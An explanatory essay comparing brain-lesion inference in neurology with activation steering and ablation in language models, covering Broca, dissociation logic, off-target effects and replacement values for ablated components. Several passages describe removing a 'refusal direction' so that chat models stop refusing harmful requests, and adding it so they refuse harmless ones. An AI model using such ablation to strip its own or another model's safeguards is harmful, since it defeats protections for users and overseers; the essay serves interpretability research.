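# Lesion inference from neuroscience and what it teaches about activation steering

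## Brain lesions and activation steering: the basic ideas

Lesion inference is a way of working out what one part of a system does by damaging it, or silencing it for a while, and seeing which behavior changes. Neurologists have studied the brain this way for more than 150 years, at first through patients with strokes and head wounds. Activation steering is a technique from AI research. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on its way to predicting the next word. In steering, a researcher changes some of those numbers while the model runs, to make a behavior more or less common. Sometimes the researcher only wants the new behavior, but often they also make a lesion inference, concluding, for example, that because silencing a part of the model stopped its refusals, that part had produced them.

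Some researchers now apply ideas from neurology to language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set portions of five small language models to zero and scored the output with a test adapted from the clinical assessment of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using evidence from stroke patients as an external standard for distinguishing a model's essential computations from its dispensable ones. How well lesion inference applies to language models depends on what each kind of experiment does.

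### Broca's patient

In 1839 Louis Victor Leborgne, a 30-year-old Frenchman, entered the Bicêtre hospital in Paris after suddenly losing his speech. He still understood what people said to him, but from then on he said only one syllable, "tan". During his 21 years there, his right side became paralyzed. In 1861 he was moved to Paul Broca's surgical ward with gangrene in his leg, and he died there. At the autopsy Broca found a lesion in the rear third of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015, *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*). He concluded that speech depended on that region.

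Leborgne's intact understanding matters about as much as his lost speech, because Broca would have learned little about speech in particular if the stroke had made him worse at everything. A lesion that impairs one task and spares another is a single dissociation. Two lesions with opposite patterns make a double dissociation, which is stronger evidence. Broca's inference was still open to dispute. He examined twelve more brains and held to his view, but his former intern, Pierre Marie, denied that the region had any role in producing speech. According to *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia*, Marie attributed the loss of speech to combined damage to Wernicke's region, another language area, and to structures deep in the brain.

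Broca had a second kind of evidence in mind when he met Leborgne. He had just heard Ernest Auburtin describe a man who had shot himself in the head and survived for a time with his frontal lobe exposed. While the man was talking, Auburtin pressed lightly on the lobe with a blade. The man's speech stopped at once ("a word that had been commenced was cut in two") and returned when Auburtin lifted the blade. The experiment is appalling by any modern standard, but it is also an early example of reversible inactivation.

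### Permanent and reversible lesions

Here, "lesion" means either damage or temporary silencing, when used to infer what a part does. The two differ in what the experimenter measures. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (Wurtz, 2015) describes monkeys that had lost part of the primary visual cortex. Just after surgery, they could not detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field. A month or two later they could, although the cortex had not grown back. An experimenter who tests the animals during those weeks measures the loss and the recovery combined.

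Reversible methods let researchers test an animal sooner after disabling tissue. Muscimol, a drug that acts on the receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA, silences tissue soon after injection, and the animal recovers within a day or so. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares the time scales of several methods. Drugs act for minutes to days and cooling takes minutes to set in, while optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, can work in milliseconds. With reversible methods, however, researchers are less certain which tissue they silenced, because drugs and cold spread into neighboring tissue and some activity in the target usually survives.

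### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

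Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes in the vectors of earlier tokens and adds something computed from them to the current token's vector. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so a researcher can silence one without affecting the others in that layer. MLP blocks work on each token's vector separately. Each neuron in a block computes a single number, and a block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

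Besides heads and neurons, an experimenter can target a direction, which is a unit vector d in the space of possible activations. The dot product dᵀh measures how much of that direction is present in an activation h. Researchers use the working assumption that many concepts correspond roughly to directions, but there are known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle.

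To measure behavior, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Their measure was the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The main advantage of this measure is that it is graded. If an intervention cuts the difference from 3.56 to 1, the model still prefers "Mary", so counting right answers would miss the damage.

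### Steering along a direction and removing it

The simplest form of activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at some layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the intervention, v the steering vector and α its strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made v by running a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. With v added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. A common method today, described in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), uses many prompts. It takes the average activation over prompts that show the wanted behavior and subtracts the average over prompts that show the unwanted one. How far steering moves the activation depends on both α and the length of v, so setting α to 2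 with a vector of length 10 moves it as far as setting α to 20 with a vector of length 1.

Directional ablation takes a direction out:

h' = h − d(dᵀh)

The term in brackets measures how much of d the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) named the operation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and applied it at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could add the direction back.

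A two-dimensional example shows how the operations differ. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let the activation be h = (4, 2). Its component along d is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Directional ablation subtracts 4d = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose component along d is zero. Additive steering with v = d and α = −3 subtracts 3d = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (2.2, −0.4), whose component along d is 1. The table also includes an activation whose component along d is very small before either operation.

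| | Before | Additive steering, α = −3 | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (4, 2) | (2.2, −0.4) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Its component along d | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second activation | (2, −1) | (0.2, −3.4) | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Its component along d | 0.4 | −2.6 | 0 |

Additive steering moves both activations the same distance along d, which leaves some of d in the first and pushes the second far past zero. Directional ablation moves each activation only as far as needed to remove its component along d, which is 4 units for the first and 0.4 for the second. Neither operation changes the components at right angles to d.

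Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, remove only part of the direction by using h' = h − a·d(dᵀh), where a is between 0 and 1. Directional ablation can also be built into the model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets. Removing d from everything the weight matrices can add to the residual stream produces the same behavior with no intervention at run time. This version resembles a permanent lesion, but anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can reverse it.

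### Silencing a component

When the target is a head or a neuron, the experimenter replaces its output with something else. Turner and colleagues class this with activation engineering too, while noting that researchers mostly use it to interpret models. There are several possible replacements, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives formal definitions. The three that matter most are these:

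- Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output the component gave on another input.

Suppose a neuron's value runs between 9 and 11 on ordinary text. Mean ablation holds it near 10, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that the later layers never normally receive from it. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary choice for this reason, and they got noisy results with it. They instead used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserved the information that a name was due but not which name it was.

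Ablation can be partial here too. Roll and colleagues made lesions of graded severity by zeroing a random 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one matrix at a time.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behavior, under stated conditions, if silencing it abolishes or weakens the behavior. Leborgne's case bears on necessity. The wording is easy to get backwards, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out. If damage to X impairs Y, then the damage is *sufficient* for the deficit, but it need not be necessary, since damage elsewhere might impair Y just as badly. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* also raises the question of whether a region still counts as necessary if the symptom lasts only until the surviving tissue adapts.

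*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures necessity in models. It ablates a circuit, meaning the set of components that supposedly carries out a task, and separately ablates a random set of the same size and makeup. The random set provides a baseline, because removing almost anything does some harm. Necessity is the accuracy left after the random ablation minus the accuracy left after the circuit ablation, all divided by the intact model's accuracy. In a made-up example, if the intact model scores 90 percent, the randomly ablated one 80 percent and the one without its circuit 35 percent, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5.

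Sufficiency is a looser term than necessity because researchers test it in at least three ways. Neuroscientists activate a region in a working brain and see whether the behavior appears. Li and Subramani describe a stricter test for models, in which a circuit must reproduce the behavior with everything else silenced. In the third test, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls denoising, researchers copy activations from a run where the model answered correctly into a run on an altered prompt, and check whether the correct answer returns. (Copying in the other direction is called resample ablation, and it tests necessity.) These tests can give different results. Activating a component may produce the behavior when the rest of the system is working but not when it is silenced, just as a light switch needs working wiring.

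The sign of the intervention matters similarly. Suppression lowers a behavior and gives evidence about what is necessary for it, while stimulation raises the behavior and gives evidence about what is sufficient. Brain researchers can do either from outside the skull. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes magnetic and electrical stimulation that impairs a region under some protocols (a "virtual lesion") and enhances performance under others. In steering, flipping the sign of α switches between suppression and stimulation. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is a separate question whether such a result means the behavior is gone or the model could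 still produce it by another route.

### How the model differs from the brain

Broca had no record of Leborgne's brain or language from before 1839. Genon and colleagues note that studies of natural lesions cannot rule out earlier causes, such as unnoticed small strokes. The brain also keeps changing after a lesion, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during a steering experiment, so the model does not learn to compensate for the damage from one prompt to the next. Later components can still offset part of an ablation within the same run, an effect called self-repair.

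An experimenter can also undo an intervention on a model exactly. Removing the added line of arithmetic restores the original model, which can then process the same prompt from the same starting state and serve as the control. An animal given muscimol needs about a day to recover, and the needle may leave some damage.

Finally, researchers can record every component of a language model. In GPT-2 Small, they can store the output of all 144 attention heads and every MLP neuron for each token, with and without the intervention. By contrast, Broca saw the damage only after his patient died, and Slonina and colleagues still call for better monitoring of how far an inactivation spreads in a living animal.

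## The assumptions behind inferring function from damage

Broca knew of a damaged region and a lost ability. To conclude anything about how healthy people speak, he also had to assume something about the makeup of brains and about what damage does to them. The field that has worked on these assumptions the most is cognitive neuropsychology, which took shape in the 1960s and uses patients with brain injuries to test theories of the normal mind. Alfonso Caramazza stated most of the assumptions in two papers in the 1980s, and Martha Farah singled out another for criticism in 1994. Together they give an argument with four premises:

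1. Modularity: the intact system has parts that work somewhat independently, and damage can impair one while missing the others.
2. Universality: all intact individuals have the same parts, connected in the same way.
3. Subtractivity: damage impairs or removes parts, and adds none.
4. Locality: the undamaged parts go on working as they did before.

Therefore, if damage to one part impairs one behavior and spares the rest, that part normally contributes to that behavior.

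Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only probable. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) treats this kind of reasoning as inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation can always overturn the conclusion. Neuropsychologists seldom test the premises. According to *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017), they defend the premises by pointing out that theories based on patients have often agreed with evidence from other methods. With a language model, a researcher can check some of the premises directly.

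### Modularity

Inferring a part's function from damage assumes that the system has separate parts with their own functions. Davies compares a mind of this kind to modular furniture or a stereo system, in which each component contributes somewhat independently to the whole. Fischer-Baum and Campana divide this assumption into two. Functional modularity means that the mind consists of distinct processes. Anatomical modularity means that local damage can impair one process and leave the others intact. A mind could be functionally modular without being anatomically modular, for example if two processes ran in the same tissue.

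The classic evidence against modularity comes from Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Davies quotes Lashley's 1930 report that rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to one part of the cortex, the area striata, as modularity predicts. But they lost the habit of running a maze after damage to *any* area of the same size. A lesion anywhere seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze if it covered more than 15 percent of the cortex, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50 percent.

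Defenders of lesion inference can reply that some functions are modular even if others are not. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, whose damage and deficit were both selective. It concludes that subtraction works for phonological short-term memory, which briefly holds the sounds of words, but allows that it may not work for word meaning or planning. I think these findings are compatible.

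The parts of a transformer are separate enough that a researcher can silence exactly one attention head, but the model's functions may not be divided the same way. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, which does not require each head to do only one job.

A direction is even less like a module, because many heads and neurons may write along it as part of different computations. Directional ablation removes all their contributions at once. Researchers have to test whether those contributions serve a single function rather than assume that they do.

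### Universality

The assumption of universality lets researchers generalize from one patient to everyone else. Davies notes that under this assumption, healthy people can differ in how well a component works, but the complete absence of a component is abnormal.

Caramazza argued that researchers should study patients one at a time. Averaging results across healthy people is legitimate if they share an architecture, but two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components, in which case their average describes neither of them. A theory gains support when it can explain each patient's performance in a series as the result of different damage to the same normal system.

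The main objection is that people may differ before they are injured. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* argues that a striking dissociation may reflect such differences rather than the lesion's location. If one person in a hundred read in an unusual way, a lesion in one of them could cause a pattern that it would not cause in anyone else. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that brain imaging also relies on universality whenever it averages across people. This is true, but it only shows that other methods have the same problem. A better defense is to find the same pattern in unrelated patients.

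Two copies of a language model have identical weights, so universality holds exactly between them. It may not hold across prompts, training runs or model families.

Caramazza's worry about averages also applies to prompts. Suppose silencing an attention head cuts a model's accuracy from 100 percent to 50 percent. The head may matter somewhat on every prompt, or it may be necessary on half of them and irrelevant on the other half, where the model gets the answer another way. The average is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to look at individual prompts to tell them apart.

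Training runs differ in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a neuron's number identifies it only within its own training run. A finding about neuron 512 can apply to another run only as a finding about a *type* of neuron, which the researcher must then locate again. Directions must also be located again in each model family. Arditi and colleagues, for example, had to compute a separate refusal direction for each chat model.

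### Subtractivity

Caramazza called the third premise transparency. He defined it as the assumption that a patient's cognitive system is fundamentally the normal one "except for a 'local' modification". Max Coltheart named it subtractivity, meaning that damage can delete boxes and arrows from psychologists' diagrams of mental processes but cannot add new ones. Fischer-Baum and Campana treat the two as the same assumption and consider it the only one specific to lesion research. Without it, a patient's behavior might reveal only how a new, post-injury system works.

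Critics of lesion inference object that brains reorganize after damage. Fischer-Baum and Campana answer that the brain can change without changing the set of mental processes. They distinguish four things that could happen after a stroke destroys region X, with different consequences for the inference.

| After the loss of region X | Subtractivity | Conclusions about location |
|---|---|---|
| Its function is lost, and other regions work as before | Holds | Sound |
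| Another region takes over the function at no cost to its own | Holds | X seems less important than it was |
| Another region takes over the function and does its own job worse | Holds | X seems to have done the other region's job |
| Other regions begin to process information in a new way | Fails | Unreliable |

The third row may describe real patients. Behrmann and Plaut studied people with damage low in the back of the left hemisphere, who read very badly and were slightly impaired at recognizing faces. People with damage on the right had the reverse problem. Behrmann and Plaut concluded that both hemispheres process both words and faces. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that, before the injury, the left side may have handled only words and the right only faces, and that the undamaged side may then have taken on some of the other's work at the expense of its own. We cannot tell from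 the patients' scores alone which account is right.

Researchers also dispute how often takeover happens. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reexamined classic studies of amputation, blindness and stroke, and found problems with the evidence that preserved tissue takes on a new role. If they are right, recovery must depend largely on abilities the brain already had.

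Davies explains that such recovery is compatible with subtractivity. A patient who has forgotten the multiplication table might work out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes. The patient could add before the injury, so the strategy uses an old component in a new way, and the diagram needs no new box. Subtractivity restricts which components exist, not how the patient uses them.

The strategy can still mislead an experimenter who scores only the answers into concluding that the patient's memory for multiplication is intact. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, make a similar point about a patient who makes no errors but takes ten times as long as normal to respond. Timing the multiplication patient's answers would probably show the difference from normal recall.

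When a language model's weights are frozen, subtractivity holds exactly for its structure, because no head or connection can appear during the experiment, though further training can change this. But the model may still reach the same output through other intact heads, much as the patient reached 24 by adding. So even with frozen weights, the survival of a behavior after an ablation does not show that the silenced component was idle in the intact model.

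Additive steering fits the premise less well than ablation does because the added vector may give later layers inputs they would never receive in normal use.

### Locality

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) defined locality as the assumption that undamaged components keep working as they did before the damage. She traced it to the view that modules are informationally encapsulated, meaning that each works without information from the others. She thought the assumption was probably wrong in general, and reinterpreted three kinds of deficit without it.

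One of these is a selective loss of knowledge about living things, which could occur even if no component of the brain is devoted to them. Suppose the brain stores what things look like in one place and what they do in another. People know animals largely by their appearance, so damage to visual knowledge would affect knowledge of animals more than knowledge of tools. It could also weaken the patient's remaining knowledge of what animals do, if that knowledge normally depends on support from visual knowledge. The patient would then seem to have lost a category, and someone who assumed locality would naturally infer that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately.

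Kosslyn and Intriligator discuss a case that separates locality from subtractivity. The patient, RV, whom Kosslyn and four other colleagues had described in 1991, had a lesion in the left frontal lobe and reduced metabolism in an area further back that helps encode shapes. He looked at patterns made by filling in cells of a four-by-five grid and, unlike healthy people, needed more time as the patterns became more complex. When the experimenters removed the grid lines inside the patterns, he no longer needed more time for the more complex ones.

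Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest that RV's shape system had become so slow that his intact system for encoding locations finished first, registering the filled cells one set of positions at a time. In healthy people the shape system finishes first, so the location system's result goes unused. Two results count against another explanation, that the grid overloaded a damaged module for lines and corners. Removing the grid did not make RV faster overall at matching patterns, and covering gridless patterns with random visual noise did not bring the complexity effect back.

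On this account RV had no new component, and the location system may have worked as it always had, but its effect on his behavior changed. "Working as before" can therefore mean either that a component follows the same rule for turning inputs into outputs or that it makes the same contribution to behavior. Lesion inference needs the second to be true, because it treats the change in behavior as a measure of what the damaged part contributed.

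Farah argued that researchers who reject the locality assumption can still draw inferences from lesions if they assume that processing is graded, distributed and interactive. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on her article, objects that rejecting locality does not require accepting that the brain spreads each representation over many units. It adds that many cognitive neuropsychologists already shared her doubts about locality. Kosslyn and Intriligator would use data from patients to constrain theories, alongside computational models and facts about the brain, but they do not expect patterns of deficits alone to reveal the architecture.

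Damaging some heads in a frozen language model doesn't change the rules the other heads follow, so locality holds in one sense. But heads in later layers receive different inputs, so their outputs can change, and locality fails in the sense that matters for lesion inference.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head B adds 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If silencing A leaves B unchanged, the total falls by 2, which is A's contribution. If B's output rises to 2.5, the total falls by only 1, which is half of A's contribution. If B depended on A and drops to 0.5, the total falls by 3, which overstates A's contribution because it includes the 1 that B lost.

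Inferring function from damage is easier in a transformer than in the cortex in one respect. Kosslyn and Intriligator note that most connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so damage to one area can disturb the areas that send it input. While a transformer computes a single next token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so an ablation in layer 10 cannot affect layers 1 to 9.

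### The microprocessor experiment

In *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, Coltheart (2017) reviewed Caramazza's assumptions after 30 years and judged them all still defensible. A harder test is to apply lesion methods to a system that people already understand, as Chater and Ganis (1991) did with a simple electrical system. They concluded that even when a system is modular, the pattern of deficits need not reveal its modules, and typically will not.

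Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried inferring function from damage on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so all 3,510 transistors could be simulated. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

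Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385, about 11 percent of the total, affected some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps carry a digit when the chip adds two large numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds such numbers while starting up, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that adds large numbers while starting up would fail too, and the transistor's label would have to change. The transistors that could be disabled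 without effect may also have functions, either in programs that nobody tested or in circuits where another part can make up for their loss.

The chip satisfies the first three premises about as well as any system could. It has distinct components, such as registers and an arithmetic unit. Copies of the chip share one design, and disabling a transistor in a simulation does not cause the chip to rewire itself. The inference still fails because it also requires tasks that correspond to what the parts do.

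A researcher can make the same mistake with a steering direction. Suppose removing a direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests but does not affect its translation or arithmetic, so the researcher calls it the refusal direction. It may instead represent that a topic is dangerous, which the model also uses to rate chemical hazards or write warning labels. The three tasks would give the same results either way. Removing the direction to stop the model from refusing harmless requests might then also make it leave out safety warnings.

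### Games and the operations behind them

One reply is that the experiment shows little about lesions, because games are the wrong level for describing what a transistor does. Starting a game involves many operations, and no transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording accept much of this, and say that lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeatedly performed a single mathematical operation.

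Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue more generally, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that researchers should distinguish the brain's processors from the processes that run on them, and should usually break a behavior into its component processes before looking for the neurons involved. Otherwise they risk a "granularity mismatch", in which they describe neurons in detail but behavior only coarsely. The microprocessor study has this mismatch because it relates one of the smallest parts of a computer to one of the largest things it does.

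An experimenter could also reduce the mismatch by making the lesion bigger. Jonas and Kording grant that removing a whole graphics chip might separate some broad functions, but they do not think that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

The reply is convincing for the chip, because engineers know which operations to test, but it is harder to apply to the brain. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article from Stanford, points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy like the chip's. Jonas and Kording add that it is extremely difficult to find a behavior that requires only one aspect of the brain.

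Language models fall in between. Nobody designed their internal operations, but researchers can write thousands of prompts that differ in a single respect. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-2 Small sentences that mostly test whether it can pick the right one of two names. Refusal is closer to a video game because it includes at least two operations, recognizing a dangerous request and producing the words that decline it. A researcher could test these separately by asking the model to classify requests without answering them and to write a polite refusal to a harmless invitation. If removing the "refusal direction" impairs only the classification, the direction is misnamed.

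## Loss of a component and disturbance elsewhere

A lesion makes a component seem to contribute more than it does if other parts need its output to keep working. In brains, one cause is diaschisis, which the neurologist Constantin von Monakow first described. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* (Noonan, Geddes and colleagues, 2022) translates the Greek as "shocked throughout" and defines it as a loss of neuronal activity after the sudden loss of input from a damaged region. An off-target effect is any change in behavior that comes from disturbing parts other than the target. This term is broader than diaschisis because it also covers stimulation and applies to models.

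How far the disturbance spreads depends on the lesion's location. Noonan and colleagues describe work by Alstott and colleagues, who deleted small groups of nodes from a computer model of the brain's connections. Deletions along the midline of the cortex disrupted coordinated activity across much of the brain, while deletions toward the side had more local effects.

### When silencing does more harm than destruction

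*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tested two brain areas that animals can lose permanently without losing a particular skill. If temporarily silencing the same areas impaired the skill, the impairment would have to come from a disturbance elsewhere in the brain.

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Rats learn to do this with precise paw movements that differ from one animal to the next, and earlier research had shown that they can still do it after losing the motor cortex. When Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats' success rate fell sharply and their paw movements became disordered. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose. Ten days after the surgery, it performed as well as before,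 even though the lesion covered far more tissue than the drug had reached. In five other rats, pulses of light that activated motor cortex neurons also disrupted the task, though the pulses were too weak to make a resting rat move.

The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A small area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Five birds lost Nif on both sides and sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The drug might have leaked into HVC, so the researchers also injected the same dose a fraction of a millimeter above Nif, closer to HVC, and found no effect on the song.

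Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif showed a larger change in HVC, which suggests that the missing input caused the change, not the electric current used to make the lesion.

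The birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing between surgery and recovery, so they cannot have relearned the song by practicing it. Otchy and colleagues think that HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability to make up for the lost input, though they do not rule out other mechanisms. In their simulation of HVC, removing the input made songs slower and more likely to break off early, and the real birds' songs changed in the same two ways. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that one could have suspected such effects at a distance, but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

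### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues use these results to distinguish two roles. An area is *instructive* for a behavior if it contributes information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. It is *permissive* if it contributes none of this but the behavior still fails when the area suddenly goes quiet. Similarly, unplugging either the power cable or the audio cable of a loudspeaker stops the music, but only the audio cable carries the signal.

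A brain region's role depends on the behavior. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but it probably has an instructive role when a young bird learns to imitate one. Likewise, rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it.

Some later evidence also suggests that Nif is permissive for adult song. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports an experiment in which 200-millisecond pulses of light were shone on the endings of Nif's axons in HVC while four birds sang. The pulses did not measurably change the songs, although the same kind of light changed HVC activity in anesthetized birds. If Nif supplied the details of each syllable, the pulses should have distorted some syllables, but four birds are too few to rule out a small effect.

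When a function recovers after a lesion, the damaged area may have been permissive, or another area may have taken over its job. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) alternate brief and prolonged silencing to tell these cases apart. They conclude that mouse visual cortex is instructive for detecting faint patterns.

### What counts as permissive in a model

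Suppose an attention head adds the same large vector to the residual stream on every input, plus a small part that depends on the text. The later layers were trained with the large vector always present. Setting the head's output to zero removes both parts and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The model may perform much worse even if the small part was useless. The large vector carries no information about the text, so its role is permissive.

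HVC adjusted to the loss of Nif within days, but in a frozen model the disturbance lasts as long as the intervention. However, the researcher can choose what the later layers receive in place of the head's output. If the behavior persists when a well-chosen constant replaces that output, the head was at most permissive for that behavior on those inputs. If no constant preserves the behavior, the variation in the head's output probably matters.

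Directional ablation raises the same problem, because the later layers may never have received a value near zero along that direction. If the component along it is always close to 10 on ordinary text, setting it to 10 would disturb the later layers less than removing it.

### How the replacement value affects the result

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model. *Deletion*, the only one that reflects what the component contributes, removes information about the input that later components would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that no training input produced.

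The common ablations combine the loss of a component with disturbance elsewhere in different proportions. The mean is usually closer to a component's normal outputs than zero is, but if those outputs form two clusters, the mean may be a value the component never produces. Resample ablation inserts an output the component produced on another input, which can be inconsistent with the other components' outputs on the current input.

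To illustrate the difference, suppose a component outputs 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. The next layer squares this number, so the model's final output is 4 or 16. The table gives the average squared difference between the intact output and the output after each ablation.

| Ablation | Value passed on | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 136 |
| Resample | 2 or 4, at random | 72 |
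| Mean | 3 | 37 |
| Optimal | 3.16 | 36 |

No replacement that ignores the input can bring the error below 36, so 36 is the error due to deletion itself. The other 100 points of error under zero ablation come from choosing zero as the replacement. In resample ablation, half of the error comes from inserting a value from a different input.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least harm:

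a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The average is over the inputs of one task. No formula gives a*, so the method starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train the model. The exact optimum cannot give a higher average L than zero, mean or resample ablation, because zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling gives an average over many constants that cannot be lower than the result for the best one.

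Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with a task that requires choosing between two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0 percent as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 percent as much as zero ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component.

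The method can also change where a function appears to be. Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt (such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of") from the larger GPT-2 XL, then restored groups of five attention layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, groups centered on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0 percent on average. When they used optimal ablation instead, the effect was concentrated in fewer layers. The same groups restored only 1.7 percent, while layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6 percent, up from 20.2 percent with noise.

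Optimal ablation also has a weakness, because its constant can contain whatever the task's inputs have in common, even though it contains no information about any particular input. If a researcher fits the constant on harmful requests alone, the best one may always signal "refuse". The model would then keep refusing, and the component would look unnecessary. Fitting the constant on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests avoids this, and mean ablation needs the same precaution.

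Researchers have still not settled on one replacement value for a removed component. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets weights to zero, while *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) replaces neurons' outputs with their average on harmless requests. The sizes of the effects in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

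### Opening a dormant route

The opposite error can occur when an intervention changes behavior through a route that the intact model does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in subspace patching, which copies one direction of an activation from one run into another.

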